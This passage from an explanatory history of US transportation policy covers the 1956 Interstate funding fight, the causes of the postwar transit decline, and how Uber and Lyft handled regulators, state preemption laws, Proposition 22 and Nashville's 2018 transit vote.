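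The federal government's 90 percent share of the cost came from the governors. They refused to pay more toward the Interstates than they already did, about $140 million a year, according to Weingroff, in *Kill The Bill*. Over ten years that was

10 × $140 million = $1.4 billion

of a system they expected to cost $24 billion. Washington would have to pay almost all the rest, and the 90 percent share survived when Congress dropped Clay's bonds.

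### The trucking lobby and the 1956 Act

Representative George Fallon of Baltimore wrote a bill to pay for the roads with higher taxes on gasoline, diesel fuel and truck tires. Truckers, oil companies and tire makers fought it. Nearly 500 truckers came to Washington, and members of Congress received an estimated 100,000 telegrams. The truckers' association parked a trailer covered with real dollar bills outside the Capitol to show how much tax a truck owner paid. The association complained that 1 percent of vehicles would account for 26 percent of the new revenue. The House rejected Fallon's bill by 292 votes to 123 in July 1955, shortly after it had also rejected Clay's plan. Speaker Sam Rayburn blamed the defeat on the people who would have to pay for the roads.

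The defeat of the highway bill is the clearest example of industry power in this history. The companies wanted the roads but stopped the bill because they did not want to pay for them.

They settled for a milder version the next year. The truckers accepted a gasoline tax one cent higher, and Representative Hale Boggs of Louisiana wrote a new set of taxes. One congressman had estimated that about half the federal gasoline tax was going to the general treasury. On the advice of Treasury Secretary George Humphrey, Boggs put the revenue into a Highway Trust Fund reserved for highways. The bureau had also sent every member of Congress a book of maps showing the planned routes in 100 urban areas. The final bill passed the Senate by 89 votes to 1, and Eisenhower signed it on June 29, 1956.

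The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorized $25 billion over 13 years for a 41,000-mile system and set the federal share at 90 percent. Senator Harry Byrd added a rule that cut payments to the states whenever the Highway Trust Fund could not cover them. The rule kept the program out of debt and tied construction closely to the amount of driving.

### What a city paid for a freeway and for a rail line

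In 1954 the governors estimated that rural Interstates would cost $13 billion and urban ones about $11 billion. Using the mileage the bureau had named in 1947, that works out to

$11 billion ÷ 2,900 miles ≈ $3.8 million a mile in cities

$13 billion ÷ 34,800 miles ≈ $370,000 a mile elsewhere

Urban freeways made up 8 percent of the mileage but nearly half the expense, because they cost roughly ten times as much per mile as rural ones. States paid a tenth of the cost, only about $380,000 per urban mile, and cities often paid little or nothing.

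There was no federal program to build rail lines in 1956. The San Francisco Bay Area planned a new network, which would replace the trains that the Key System had run across the bay. In 1962 voters in three counties agreed to borrow $792 million for it. For a planned 75 miles, local taxpayers were pledging

$792 million ÷ 75 ≈ $10.6 million a mile

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because prices had risen since 1954 and the rail plan included subways and stations. The federal share made the larger difference, as the table shows for two projects with the same price.

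| Project costing $100 million | Largest federal share | Left for the state, city or riders |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate highway, from 1956 | $90 million | $10 million |
| Rail line, 1956 to 1964 | none | $100 million |
| Rail line under the 1964 transit law | $67 million | $33 million |
| Rail line after the 1973 highway law | $80 million | $20 million |

In 1957, a mayor choosing between a freeway and a rail line could get the freeway for a tenth of what the rail line would cost the city, even if the rail line would have moved more people. That price did not include the loss of the homes and taxable property that the freeway would remove. But a city that refused the freeway could not spend the federal money on trains.

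### Was it the carmakers' program?

Rose thinks the picture of a united business lobby getting its way from a friendly government "obscures far more than it explains." He finds truckers, engineers, governors, farm groups and two presidents so divided that they put up with traffic jams for a decade instead of compromising. Other evidence supports the view that people outside the car industry mattered at least as much as people in it.

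Government engineers drew the map and decided that the highways should go through cities. In November 1939 MacDonald asked the auto clubs' association, AAA, to promote the plan in every community, so at that point the government was recruiting the lobby. Engineers also defended their authority. When Roosevelt's planning board proposed a federal agency in 1942 to coordinate railroads, highways and other transportation, the director of the state highway officials' association ridiculed it as another Washington bureau.

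Mayors and downtown merchants also wanted freeways, because they were losing shoppers to the suburbs and hoped fast roads would bring those shoppers back. Clay presented his plan to two national meetings of city officials in the same week of December 1954. The Senate's 1955 bill required a public hearing before a highway could bypass a town, which shows that lawmakers expected complaints from places the roads would miss.

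Expressways through cities were in the 1939 and 1944 plans, and Clay's committee set aside $4 billion for more of them. Much later, Clay misremembered this and said that others had added them to the original program.

The carmakers still did more than anyone else to promote the idea that gasoline taxes should be reserved for roads, and they kept the subject in front of the public. In 1953 GM gave the $25,000 first prize in an essay contest on better highways to Robert Moses, who had dismissed Futurama as too expensive to be practical. But Rose notes that car executives stayed out of the dispute over the gasoline tax that held up the bill.

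Congress would very probably have built a large highway system without GM, since the country had 62 million registered vehicles, an engineering plan and a president who wanted the system. The lobby more plausibly influenced how it was funded. If the lobby had not campaigned for two decades against spending fuel taxes on anything but roads, Congress might have left the revenue in the general treasury, where transit could have competed for it. Transit might still have received nothing, as it had before 1956.

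### Freeway revolts and money for transit

Residents of some cities began to resist freeways. In January 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to oppose seven of the ten routes in the state's plan for the city. By December 1962 the Interstate program "needed a rescuer," according to *The Battle of Its Life* (Weingroff, 2006), although construction was continuing at a record pace.

Opponents objected to losing homes, parks and waterfronts. By later federal estimates, highway construction displaced more than 475,000 households in the program's first two decades. Black neighborhoods suffered badly, partly because land there was cheap and partly because their residents had little political power. In Nashville, Black business owners sued to stop Interstate 40 and lost. In Memphis, residents persuaded the Supreme Court in 1971 that the government could not run a highway through Overton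 Park without looking for reasonable alternatives, as the law required. In Boston, Governor Francis Sargent, a former public works commissioner, halted most highway building inside the outer ring road in 1970 and later canceled an expressway whose path the state had already partly cleared.

The revolts stopped particular roads, but the federal government still offered to pay 90 percent of the cost of Interstates. Giving cities another choice required new laws. The Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 was the first to pay a large part of the cost of building transit. It offered grants of up to two-thirds of the project costs that fares could not repay, and it authorized $375 million over three years. That averaged $125 million a year, while the Interstates averaged about $1.9 billion, fifteen times as much. Transit money also had to come from the general budget each year, while highway money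 came automatically from the gasoline tax.

Supporters of transit then sought money from the Highway Trust Fund. Boggs defended the fund until his death in October 1972, and an attempt to open it to transit failed that year. Secretary of Transportation John Volpe, who had run the Interstate program for its first few months in 1956, argued that cities should be able to spend some of the money on transit.

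In the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973, Congress let cities spend their share of a road program worth about $800 million a year on buses and, soon afterward, on rail. The act also let a city and its state give up a planned urban Interstate and ask for an equal amount from the general treasury for transit. Boston used this provision to help build a new rail line along the path of its canceled expressway.

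Most of the trust fund continued to go to highways. In 1982 Congress raised the gasoline tax to nine cents a gallon and gave transit a permanent share of one cent. Highways and transit have since competed for money in the same periodic bill, including the one Congress took up in 2026.

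## How much of public transit's decline the companies caused

By 1964, when Congress began paying a large part of the cost of building public transit, Americans were making almost two-thirds fewer transit trips than in 1946, and streetcars had nearly disappeared. Car, bus, oil and tire companies had wanted some of this to happen. Judging how much of it they caused requires comparing their actions with everything else that was driving riders away, starting with when each happened.

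### Ridership and car ownership, 1920 to 1970

The trip counts below come from the American Public Transportation Association's *2013 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2013) and the car figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). A trip is one boarding, so a rider who changes streetcars counts twice. The bus column includes trolleybuses, which draw electricity from overhead wires, and the subway column includes elevated lines. The car column leaves out trucks.

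| Year | All transit trips (billions) | Streetcar | Bus | Subway | Cars (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 15.6 | 13.8 | not counted | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| 1926 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 19.3 |
| 1933 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 20.7 |
| 1940 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 27.5 |
| 1946 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 28.2 |
| 1950 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 40.3 |
| 1956 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 54.2 |
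| 1960 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 61.7 |
| 1970 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 89.2 |

Streetcars lost 0.9 billion trips between 1920 and 1926, while buses gained 2 billion. Slater concludes that buses, not family cars, caused the streetcar's first losses. Buses explain the losses only until 1926. Over the next three years, streetcars lost another 1.1 billion trips and buses gained only 0.6 billion, while the number of cars grew by almost 4 million. In the Depression, transit trips fell by a third from 1929 to 1933, but car registrations fell by only 11 percent. Streetcars had already lost 45 percent of their 1920 trips by 1936, the year the Fitzgerald brothers organized National City Lines.

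World War II briefly reversed transit's decline. The government strictly rationed gasoline, tires and cars, which left most commuters few ways to get to work except transit (Bloom 2024, *This Single Photo of a Packed Trolley Illustrates the Ups and Downs*). Between 1941 and 1944, car registrations fell by 14 percent, while transit trips rose by 64 percent and even streetcar trips rose by 56 percent. Wartime jobs account for part of the increase, but it is still the best evidence that ridership depended heavily on whether people could drive.

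When rationing ended, riders left quickly. Transit lost 12.5 billion annual trips between 1946 and 1956, while the number of cars nearly doubled. That was 77 percent of the whole loss from 1946 to 1970, and it came before the 1956 highway act could have had any effect. The wartime peak exaggerates the point, however. Measured from 1940, only 37 percent of the loss by 1970 had happened by 1956. Trips per person fell from 115.8 in 1950 to 36.1 in 1970, according to English (2018), in *Why Did America Give Up on Mass Transit?*

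Subways lost a third of their trips by 1956 and then almost none through 1970, while buses and streetcars together lost 74 percent from 1946 to 1970. Subway trains did not share the road with cars, which probably helped. Subways also held up better because they served a few large, dense cities where driving was slow and parking scarce.

### Cities with and without National City Lines

Small cities began switching to buses well before General Motors (GM) paid for any conversions. By Slater's figures, 10 percent of cities with transit had only buses in 1924 and 20 percent in 1929, three years before GM set up its first company for replacing streetcars. In 1937 only 39 cities, or 4 percent, still relied on streetcars alone, and half had only buses. That gives

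39 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 975 cities with transit, about 490 of them with only buses

National had companies in 27 cities in 1939. Even if it had converted all of them to buses itself, they would have made up about 5 or 6 percent of the all-bus cities.

Counting cities this way gives a town of 17,000 the same weight as Los Angeles. Wilkins reports that National's purchases in the 1930s were all in cities of fewer than 100,000 people, except Tulsa, whose transit company was already in serious trouble. National bought its larger systems later. Wilkins names five of those and lists 24 other large cities and regions, including Boston, Detroit, Denver and Dallas, where he knows of no documented role for National. Most of the 24 lost their streetcars too. The exceptions usually had a tunnel, a subway or a local political reason to keep them.

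The dates do not suggest that National's large cities lost their streetcars sooner.

| City | Who ran the streetcars | When they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Company with no National role | 1933 |
| Honolulu | Company with no National role | 1941 |
| Oakland | National's group from 1946 | 1948 |
| Minneapolis and St. Paul | New local owners | 1950s |
| Baltimore | National | 1960s |
| St. Louis | National, with a large stake from 1940 | 1960s |
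| Los Angeles (yellow cars) | National from 1945, public authority from 1958 | 1963 |
| Philadelphia | National from 1954 | Still running |

Wilkins writes that the previous owners in Los Angeles had decided before the war that only three lines were worth keeping, and that National continued to run five. He attributes the survival of Philadelphia's streetcars to National's clumsy dealings with city officials, and he thinks National intended to abandon all its rail lines eventually.

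The comparison favors National among large cities. A company buying a streetcar system in 1945 or 1954 could only buy one that had survived until then, so National's large cities were bound to have late closing dates. The bias runs the other way among small cities, because National chose systems that were already weak. The groups of cities with and without National's influence also overlap. Wilkins counts Minneapolis and Seattle as free of that influence, although Guilbault identified former National and GM men there.

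Wilkins also gives no passenger counts, so his list cannot show whether National's cities lost riders faster. That depends partly on whether buses were worse than the streetcars they replaced. St. Clair (1981), in *The Motorization and Decline of Urban Public Transit, 1935–1950*, compared costs and profits in national trade figures and concluded that they were. Trolleybuses also did better than motor buses in those figures. Slater cites Philadelphia, which reported in 1961 that its rail lines cost 93.5 cents a mile to run and its buses 47.7 cents. St. Clair and Slater could both be right, because streetcars had survived mainly on busy lines, and cost per mile, like San Francisco's cost per hour, doesn't account for how full the vehicles were.

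National took part in only about 10 percent of the cases in which American cities lost their streetcars, according to Dawid (2015), in *The Real Story Behind the Death of Streetcars in the United States*, a summary of a Vox article. As a rough illustration, suppose its cities also had 10 percent of the country's transit riders, and that replacing their streetcars drove away a fifth of those riders who would otherwise have stayed. The national loss would be

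0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent of riders

Doubling National's share of riders would raise the estimate to 4 percent, while actual ridership fell by 69 percent between 1946 and 1970. The assumed loss of a fifth is probably too high, since ridership rose on the New York lines that a GM affiliate converted in 1936. But the estimate leaves out cities where GM's salesmen and former employees pushed for buses without any investment by National.

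### Britain and Toronto

British cities gave up their streetcars (trams) at about the same time as American cities did, although GM had no part in running British buses. About half of the British closures that Slater counts up to 1939 came between 1931 and 1935. Around 1920, British buses cost more than twice as much per passenger as trams, but by the 1930s the costs were similar. British operators mostly charged by distance, so better buses and the expense of renewing old track could make streetcars uneconomic even without a fixed five-cent fare.

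Canada followed the same pattern without National, according to Wilkins, but Toronto kept its streetcars. It replaced its whole fleet with used PCC cars, a modern streetcar the industry developed in the 1930s, which it bought at bargain prices. Only three cities in the United States and Canada re-equipped completely with these cars. Few American companies had the money, and New York Railways, which had 1,500 streetcars, bought its last new ones in 1914. Toronto is good evidence that a large city could keep its streetcars if someone paid to replace the old cars, but one example isn't enough to tell how many other cities would have done so.

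Many places lost their streetcars, with or without GM, but losing most transit riders was less common. English writes that much of the rest of the world did not have a collapse like the American one. The conspiracy account is about streetcars, and it does little to explain why so many Americans also stopped riding the buses that replaced them.

### How highways moved people out of cities

Transit declined partly because people moved to places where it worked badly. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of large American metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent, while the number of people living inside the 1950 borders of their main cities fell by 17 percent. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow 2007) estimated how much of that fall came from new highways.

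States built more roads where suburbs were already growing, so a simple comparison of cities with many highways and cities with few would be misleading. Baum-Snow therefore used the map of interstate routes that the federal government approved in 1947. Its planners mainly wanted to connect distant cities, so a city near several other large cities got more routes whether or not its residents were likely to move out.

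He studied 139 metropolitan areas in three steps:

1. He counted "rays," meaning highways running from the central business district to the suburbs. A highway that passed through the city counted as two rays.
2. He used the rays on the 1947 map to predict how many each city would actually get by 1990. Each planned ray led to about half a ray more than the city would otherwise have had.
3. He compared the predicted rays with the change in city population, allowing for the city's size, the growth of the whole metropolitan area and incomes.

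The main equation was

change in log of city population = a + b × (new rays) + other factors

His estimates of b were mostly between −0.09 and −0.14, and he settled on −0.09. For one highway through a city, the effect is

2 rays × −0.09 = −0.18

or about 18 percent fewer residents than the city would otherwise have had. Baum-Snow calculated that without the Interstates the cities' total population would have grown by 8 percent instead of falling by 17 percent. Highways explained about a third of the gap between the cities' growth and that of their metropolitan areas.

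The method fails if the 1947 planners sent more routes to cities that were going to lose people anyway. There is some reason to worry about this because the engineers behind the 1944 law also wanted to revive downtowns, although Baum-Snow notes that the law itself did not mention local commuting. But his checks are reassuring. The planned routes did not predict which cities lost population between 1910 and 1950 and, unlike the highways that states built, had no clear connection with how fast metropolitan areas grew in the 1940s.

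Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) praised parts of Baum-Snow's study but questioned how much anyone could learn from its results. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?* (2009), they argued that suburbs were outgrowing cities well before 1950, mainly because of consumer preferences, rising wealth and better transportation and communications. This is a good objection to blaming highways for all suburban growth, but a weaker one to Baum-Snow's estimate, which compares metropolitan areas that all experienced the same national trend and leaves two-thirds of the gap to other causes.

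The study measures where people lived, not how they traveled, so it does not directly show how many riders transit lost. In *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies*, Baum-Snow (2011) later found that highways moved homes out of cities much more than they moved jobs. Many new suburban residents therefore still worked in the city but lived too far apart for a bus to collect them cheaply.

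Highways also came too late to explain the first postwar losses. By 1960 transit had already lost 60 percent of its 1946 trips, while the typical metropolitan area in the 2007 study still had no Interstate reaching its center. People also took time to move in response to highways, and the estimated effect from 1950 to 1970 was only about half the effect over the full 40 years.

### Mortgage rules, wages and service cuts

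Federal mortgage rules fit the timing of transit's decline better than the Interstates do. Congress created the Federal Housing Administration in 1934 to insure home loans, which let lenders accept smaller down payments and longer repayment periods. The agency's appraisal rules favored new detached houses in white suburbs and gave lower ratings to older, denser and racially mixed neighborhoods. From 1944 the government also guaranteed home loans for veterans. Many families could then buy a suburban house more easily than one near a streetcar line, years before the Interstates opened.

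The size of the effect on transit is uncertain, and Baum-Snow did not estimate it. Because the mortgage rules applied nationwide, they cannot explain why cities with more highways lost more people. The highways and the mortgage rules probably reinforced each other, since highways opened up land and insured loans helped people buy the houses built on it. Builders and lenders had a more direct stake in the mortgage rules than carmakers did.

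Rising wages hurt transit most where traffic was slow. Slater calls the driver's labor the biggest expense in running transit, and the cost of that labor for each mile is

hourly wage ÷ average speed

If car traffic slows a streetcar from 12 miles an hour to 8, its labor cost per mile rises by half even if wages stay the same. The historian Peter Norton, whom Dawid quotes, says that streetcars could not keep to their schedules once about 10 percent of people were driving. People who switched to cars therefore made service worse for those who still rode streetcars.

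Transit companies then had less money, and many cut service. English considers these cuts the main cause of the decline and argues that people ride when service is good. Others think better service would not have been enough. Drukker and Winston (2023), in *Is Public Bus Transit a Competitor or a Subordinate to Public Rail*, attribute the losses of the 1950s to rising incomes and car ownership, and add that fare regulation had already weakened private rail companies. They cite a 1998 study by Winston and a colleague, which found that transit's share of travel would decline even if drivers paid the full cost of their trips and transit ran as often as it should. But that study came decades after most suburbs were built, so it is weak evidence of what good service could have achieved in 1950.

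### Company action, public policy and consumer choice

The table gives the main responsibility for each cause and the part that companies played in it.

| Cause | Mainly due to | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions in National's cities | Company action | Direct, through ownership and supply contracts |
| Growth in car ownership | Consumer choice | Carmakers sold the cars and promoted street rules that made driving easier |
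| Fixed fares and paving duties | Public policy | Street railways had agreed to them, and at first the fixed fare protected them |
| Old equipment and reduced service | Transit companies | Some owners had taken on too much debt; rules on fares left others short of money |
| Highways through cities | Public policy | Engineers and mayors planned them; carmakers promoted them |
| Gasoline taxes reserved for roads | Public policy | The highway lobby campaigned for this for decades |
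| Mortgage rules | Public policy | Little sign of carmakers' involvement |

Consumer choice was probably the largest cause of transit's losses before 1956. Americans bought cars in the 1920s, when roads were still poor, and again as soon as World War II ended. But their choices depended partly on rules that companies had helped to write. A commuter in 1950 who found the streetcar slower than the car was responding to conditions on streets that the two shared, as the 1928 model ordinance had provided. Nobody knows how many of those commuters would have kept riding if streetcars had had their own lanes, because almost no American city tried this on a large scale.

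The industry's influence on road funding is also hard to separate from public demand. Drivers wanted better roads, but federal money made an urban Interstate far cheaper for a city than a rail line. Some people who then moved to the suburbs and drove to work would have done so under any policy. Others were choosing between a bus service that had less money every year and a new highway that the industry had helped make easier to pay for.

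## Uber, Lyft and transit ballots, 2012 to 2020

A century after the jitneys, people again began selling rides in their own cars. Lyft started in San Francisco in 2012, and Uber, which had begun with licensed black cars, soon offered a similar service. Passengers ordered a car through a phone app, and the company set the price and kept a share of it. The business became known as ride-hailing.

Both companies were also developing automated vehicles, which would have saved them the cost of a driver. In a 2019 letter to investors quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, listed self-driving cars among the company's businesses. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Almost every ride they sold in those years had a human driver, but their record shows how two companies that hoped to run robotaxis dealt with cities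 and voters.

### Starting before the rules existed

Street railways had persuaded cities and states to restrict the jitneys within a few years, but Uber and Lyft grew too quickly for taxi companies to do the same to them. Uber and Lyft often started service without the permits taxis needed, gave new passengers free rides and paid bonuses to drivers who signed up.

Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Uber State Interference*, studied the companies' tactics in six states, using lobbying records and officials' emails. They wrote for two labor advocacy groups that wanted stricter rules, and their language is hostile, but the events they describe are specific. In Pennsylvania, state regulators sought an $11.3 million fine from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million in 2017. That comes to

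$3.5 million ÷ 120,000 ≈ $29 a violation

Philadelphia's taxi regulator ordered rides through Uber's app to ticket the drivers and impound their cars. Uber promised to cover the drivers' costs and began blocking ride requests from the regulator's staff. Ten months later, Uber was still operating illegally and had more than 12,000 drivers in the city. In Portland, Oregon, Uber tagged the accounts of 16 officials and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in 16 days.

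The companies had a reasonable complaint about the old rules. Borkholder and colleagues partly attribute the companies' rapid growth to frustration with taxis and transit, and taxi companies lobbied cities against special treatment for the newcomers. A council that listened only to taxi owners could have kept out a service that residents wanted. But by the time a council voted, the companies had thousands of customers they could mobilize against it. Uber used its app to tell passengers that local officials were about to force it out, sometimes when officials were only proposing background checks.

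### How states took the rules away from cities

Uber and Lyft then asked state legislatures for preemption laws, which override city rules. By January 2018, 41 states had taken away some or all of local governments' power to regulate ride-hailing, according to Borkholder and colleagues. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that favors stronger labor protections, later counted 44. It also counted 34 states with laws that define ride-hailing drivers as something other than employees or exempt them from protections that employees have.

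Lobbyists for the companies said that a patchwork of city rules raised costs and made the service worse. The argument has some merit, since a driver might pick up passengers in several suburbs in one evening and need a permit from each. Borkholder and colleagues reply that a company able to change its prices every three minutes can cope with different local rules. This answers the complaint better for fees and data reporting than for driver permits. A state could also have set minimum standards and let cities add to them.

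The companies also had reason to go to the states because cities have little say over whether workers count as employees, who are entitled to benefits such as a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. Experts cited by Borkholder and colleagues estimated that treating drivers as employees would raise the companies' operating expenses by 30 percent.

Uber had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. It wrote or helped write the first drafts of the bills in Oregon and Ohio, and a Florida senator's staff sent Uber a draft they called "our Uber language." These laws are a clearer case of companies writing the rules than anything carmakers did at Herbert Hoover's traffic conferences, where the drafters had to satisfy railways, insurers and city officials. Still, legislators are free to reject a company's draft, and many states wanted uniform rules anyway.

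Texas had the longest fight. Austin's council required ride-hailing drivers to give fingerprints for background checks, as taxi drivers had to. Uber and Lyft gathered support for a ballot measure to replace the ordinance. A week before the vote, King (2016) reported in *Money Doesn't Talk, It Swears* that the companies had committed $8.1 million to the campaign, while the main opposition group had raised about $100,000. Voters kept the council's rules in May 2016, and both companies stopped service in Austin two days later.

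A year later the legislature passed House Bill 100, which replaced local rules throughout Texas. The table shows the main differences, based on the comparison by Borkholder and colleagues.

| Rule | Austin | Houston | House Bill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company needs a permit | Yes, fees varied | Yes, 2 percent of gross revenue | Yes, state agency sets the fee |
| Driver needs a city permit | Yes | Yes | No |
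| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on a driver's hours | 12 in any 24 | 12 in any 24 | None |
| Limit on higher prices at busy times | Yes | No | No |

The law still required companies to check drivers' criminal records. Cities lost fees they could have spent on enforcement or transport planning, as well as control over how many hours a driver could work.

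Uber had 26 lobbyists in Texas for the 2017 session and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million on them. Governor Greg Abbott was already campaigning to limit the power of cities in general, so the legislature needed less persuading than the size of that effort suggests. But Texas seems unlikely to have written this particular law, with these omissions, if Uber and Lyft had not asked for it.

### California's Proposition 22

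A 2019 California law made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, and the state sued Uber and Lyft for failing to comply. The companies responded to the law with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, in November 2020.

California's Proposition 22 let ride-hailing and delivery companies classify drivers as contractors if they met certain conditions, according to DLA Piper's *California Proposition 22 upheld* (2024). It guaranteed drivers at least 120 percent of the local minimum wage for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting for one. Drivers did not get workers' compensation, the state's insurance for injuries at work. The measure also displaced many local rules on drivers' pay and benefits. A supporter quoted in Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments* argued that 58 counties and more than 480 cities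 could not each set their own rules. The Partnership for Working Families, one of the two groups behind *Uber State Interference*, replied that the point was to stifle local policy.

Voters approved it by about 59 percent to 41. The companies spent $224 million, according to a CalMatters headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*, a law firm's guide to pending cases. With roughly 10 million votes in favor, that was

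$224 million ÷ 10 million ≈ $22 for each yes vote

In Austin the companies had spent about $200 for each vote on their side and lost. The content of the two measures may explain the different outcomes more than the spending does. Proposition 22 included some new benefits for drivers, and during the campaign the companies warned that they might suspend service in California. The Austin vote was mainly about whether to overrule the city council on fingerprint checks for drivers.

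The trial court held the whole measure invalid. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling but struck out some provisions, according to Justia's *Law Classifying Gig Workers as Contractors Upheld in California Supreme Court*. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the classification of drivers as contractors in *Castellanos v. State of California*. The challengers had argued that the state constitution gave the legislature sole power over workers' compensation, but the court held that voters share that power. It left open whether other parts of the measure improperly limit what the legislature can do.

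### What Uber told investors about public transit

Uber had long described itself as an ally of public transit. In October 2016 it endorsed a $54 billion measure to build 62 miles of light rail around Seattle, according to GeekWire, and voters passed it the next month. Babadjanov (2016), in *Uber Endorses ST3*, took the endorsement as a sign that the company expected automated ride-hailing to complement trains and buses.

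In its April 2019 filing for a stock market listing, Uber said its growth depended on competing better with public transportation, a market it valued at $1 trillion (CNN, 2019). People traveled 4.4 trillion miles a year by public transit in the 63 countries where Uber operated. The company also said it used driver incentives to attract passengers from transit and private cars.

Passengers rode about 26 billion miles on Uber's platform in 2018, according to the passage quoted in Stratechery's *Uber Questions*. Attracting just 1 percent of transit travel would have added

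4.4 trillion × 0.01 = 44 billion miles

or 1.7 times as much as all the travel it already had.

Companies about to sell stock have a reason to make their potential market look large. Uber's estimate of its total market, 11.9 trillion miles, even included countries where it did not yet operate. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how many transit riders Uber expected to win, but better evidence of its incentives. The endorsement in Seattle does not contradict the filing, because Uber could gain both from carrying people to a train station and from replacing their bus ride. GM's incentives were similarly mixed when it sold both cars and buses.

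### What ride-hailing did to transit and traffic

Ride-hailing could draw passengers away from buses, or make trains more useful by getting people to the station and home late at night. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

In *Is Uber a Substitute or Complement for Public Transit?* (2018), Jonathan Hall, Craig Palsson and Joseph Price compared changes in transit ridership across metropolitan areas that Uber entered at different times, and used Google searches to estimate how heavily people in each area used Uber. They found that ridership at the average agency was 5 percent higher two years after Uber arrived. The gains were larger in big cities and at smaller agencies.

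Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt came to the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (2019). They followed large cities for more than a decade, allowing for changes in service and other influences on ridership. For each year after ride-hailing arrived, bus ridership fell by 1.7 percent and subway ridership by 1.3 percent. After eight years, a bus system that started with 100,000 daily trips would have

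100,000 × 0.983⁸ ≈ 87,000

The results may be partly compatible. Hall and colleagues measured Uber's effect while the service was still small, and their average includes many small transit agencies. Graehler and colleagues studied large systems over a longer period. Hall's result could be skewed because Uber chose which cities to enter first, and those cities may have differed from the rest in ways that helped transit. The steady yearly loss that Graehler and colleagues found could include the effects of other slow changes that began around the same time. The later study is probably the better guide to large cities once ride-hailing became common, but the loss it found is far smaller than transit's loss after 1946.

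The evidence on traffic in San Francisco is stronger. Erhardt and other colleagues, in *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?* (2019), collected data from the Uber and Lyft apps on where cars were available and combined it with measured travel times. They then used a traffic model to estimate what the city would have been like without the two companies. Between 2010 and 2016, weekday hours of delay rose by 62 percent, compared with 22 percent in the model without ride-hailing. The companies therefore accounted for

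(62 − 22) ÷ 62 ≈ 65 percent

of the increase. The result depends on assumptions about how passengers would otherwise have traveled. A survey cited by Borkholder and colleagues gives some support to the idea that many would not have driven, since a third of San Francisco's ride-hailing passengers said they would have taken transit for their latest trip. San Francisco is also dense and had unusually heavy ride-hailing, so the effect was probably smaller in most cities.

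### Nashville's 2018 transit referendum

In 2016, opponents of transit ballot measures in many cities argued that ride-hailing and self-driving cars would soon make buses and trains obsolete, according to Streetsblog's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism* (2016). Opponents in Nashville, Tennessee, made the same argument in 2018.

Mayor Megan Barry proposed five light rail lines, four rapid bus routes and a tunnel under downtown, with higher sales, hotel, rental car and business taxes to help pay for them. Metro Nashville's *Transit Improvement Program* (2017) put construction at $5.4 billion in 2017 dollars. With operations and debt payments through 2032, the total was $8.9 billion. The gap between the two figures gave opponents one of their most effective arguments.

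*Derailed* (Accuardi, 2019) draws on interviews with more than forty people from both sides. Accuardi wrote it for TransitCenter, a foundation that supports public transit and had helped the city and its chamber of commerce. Supporters spent more than $3 million, which the chamber raised mostly from businesses and institutions. Vanderbilt University and its medical center each gave $100,000. The main opposition group, NoTax4Tracks, spent about $1 million. Around three-quarters of its donations came through Nashville Smart, a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors. The known backers included Lee Beaman, a car dealer who served as the group's treasurer.

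Many supporters blamed the industrialists Charles and David Koch. Their group Americans for Prosperity did help, with a voter database and visits to about 6,000 homes, but senior staff on both sides told Accuardi that most of the anonymous money was probably local.

Opponents used technology in several ways:

- NoTax4Tracks claimed that self-driving cars and ride-hailing would make the system obsolete within 15 to 20 years, about the time needed to build it, according to Apolitical's *Why hype over driverless cars could threaten the future of public transport*.
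- Americans for Prosperity's *Here’s Why We Don’t Need the Nashville Transit Plan* (2018) left out self-driving cars and argued that ride-hailing was already solving the problem without government help.
- Councilman Robert Swope proposed self-driving electric buses and stacked highways for $1.65 billion, according to WPLN's *Nashville Councilman Wants Self-Driving Buses and Stacked Interstates*. He worked on the plan with The Digit Group, a consultancy.

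The city's program also listed automated vehicles among the technologies transit should adopt, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to build rail before those vehicles were ready.

Accuardi's answer was that cars take up too much space, whoever drives them. A lane of light rail or rapid buses can carry up to 25,000 people an hour and a lane of cars about 1,600. This is a strong argument in a large, dense city, but weaker in Nashville. Planners expected no more than 11,300 daily trips on any of the light rail lines in 2040. If a tenth of those came in the busiest hour, that would be

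11,300 × 0.10 = 1,130 people

in both directions together, fewer than one car lane could carry. Accuardi himself thought the plan spent too much on rail. It raised yearly spending on bus service by about $30 million, although the transit agency's own long-range plan had recommended $170 million.

On May 1, 2018, voters rejected the plan by 64 percent to 36. Mass Transit's *TN* (2018) reported more than 78,000 votes against it and nearly 44,000 in favor. Barry had resigned in March after pleading guilty to theft over spending connected with an affair, and support in the polls fell most after that. Many Black residents distrusted her administration, and the opposition's spokesman told them, "They get the light rail, we get the bus and the bill." The chamber's polling after the vote found that people who had not been expected to vote worried mostly about the cost and the lack of leadership.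 The promise of self-driving cars also gave some people a reason to vote no, though probably a minor one.

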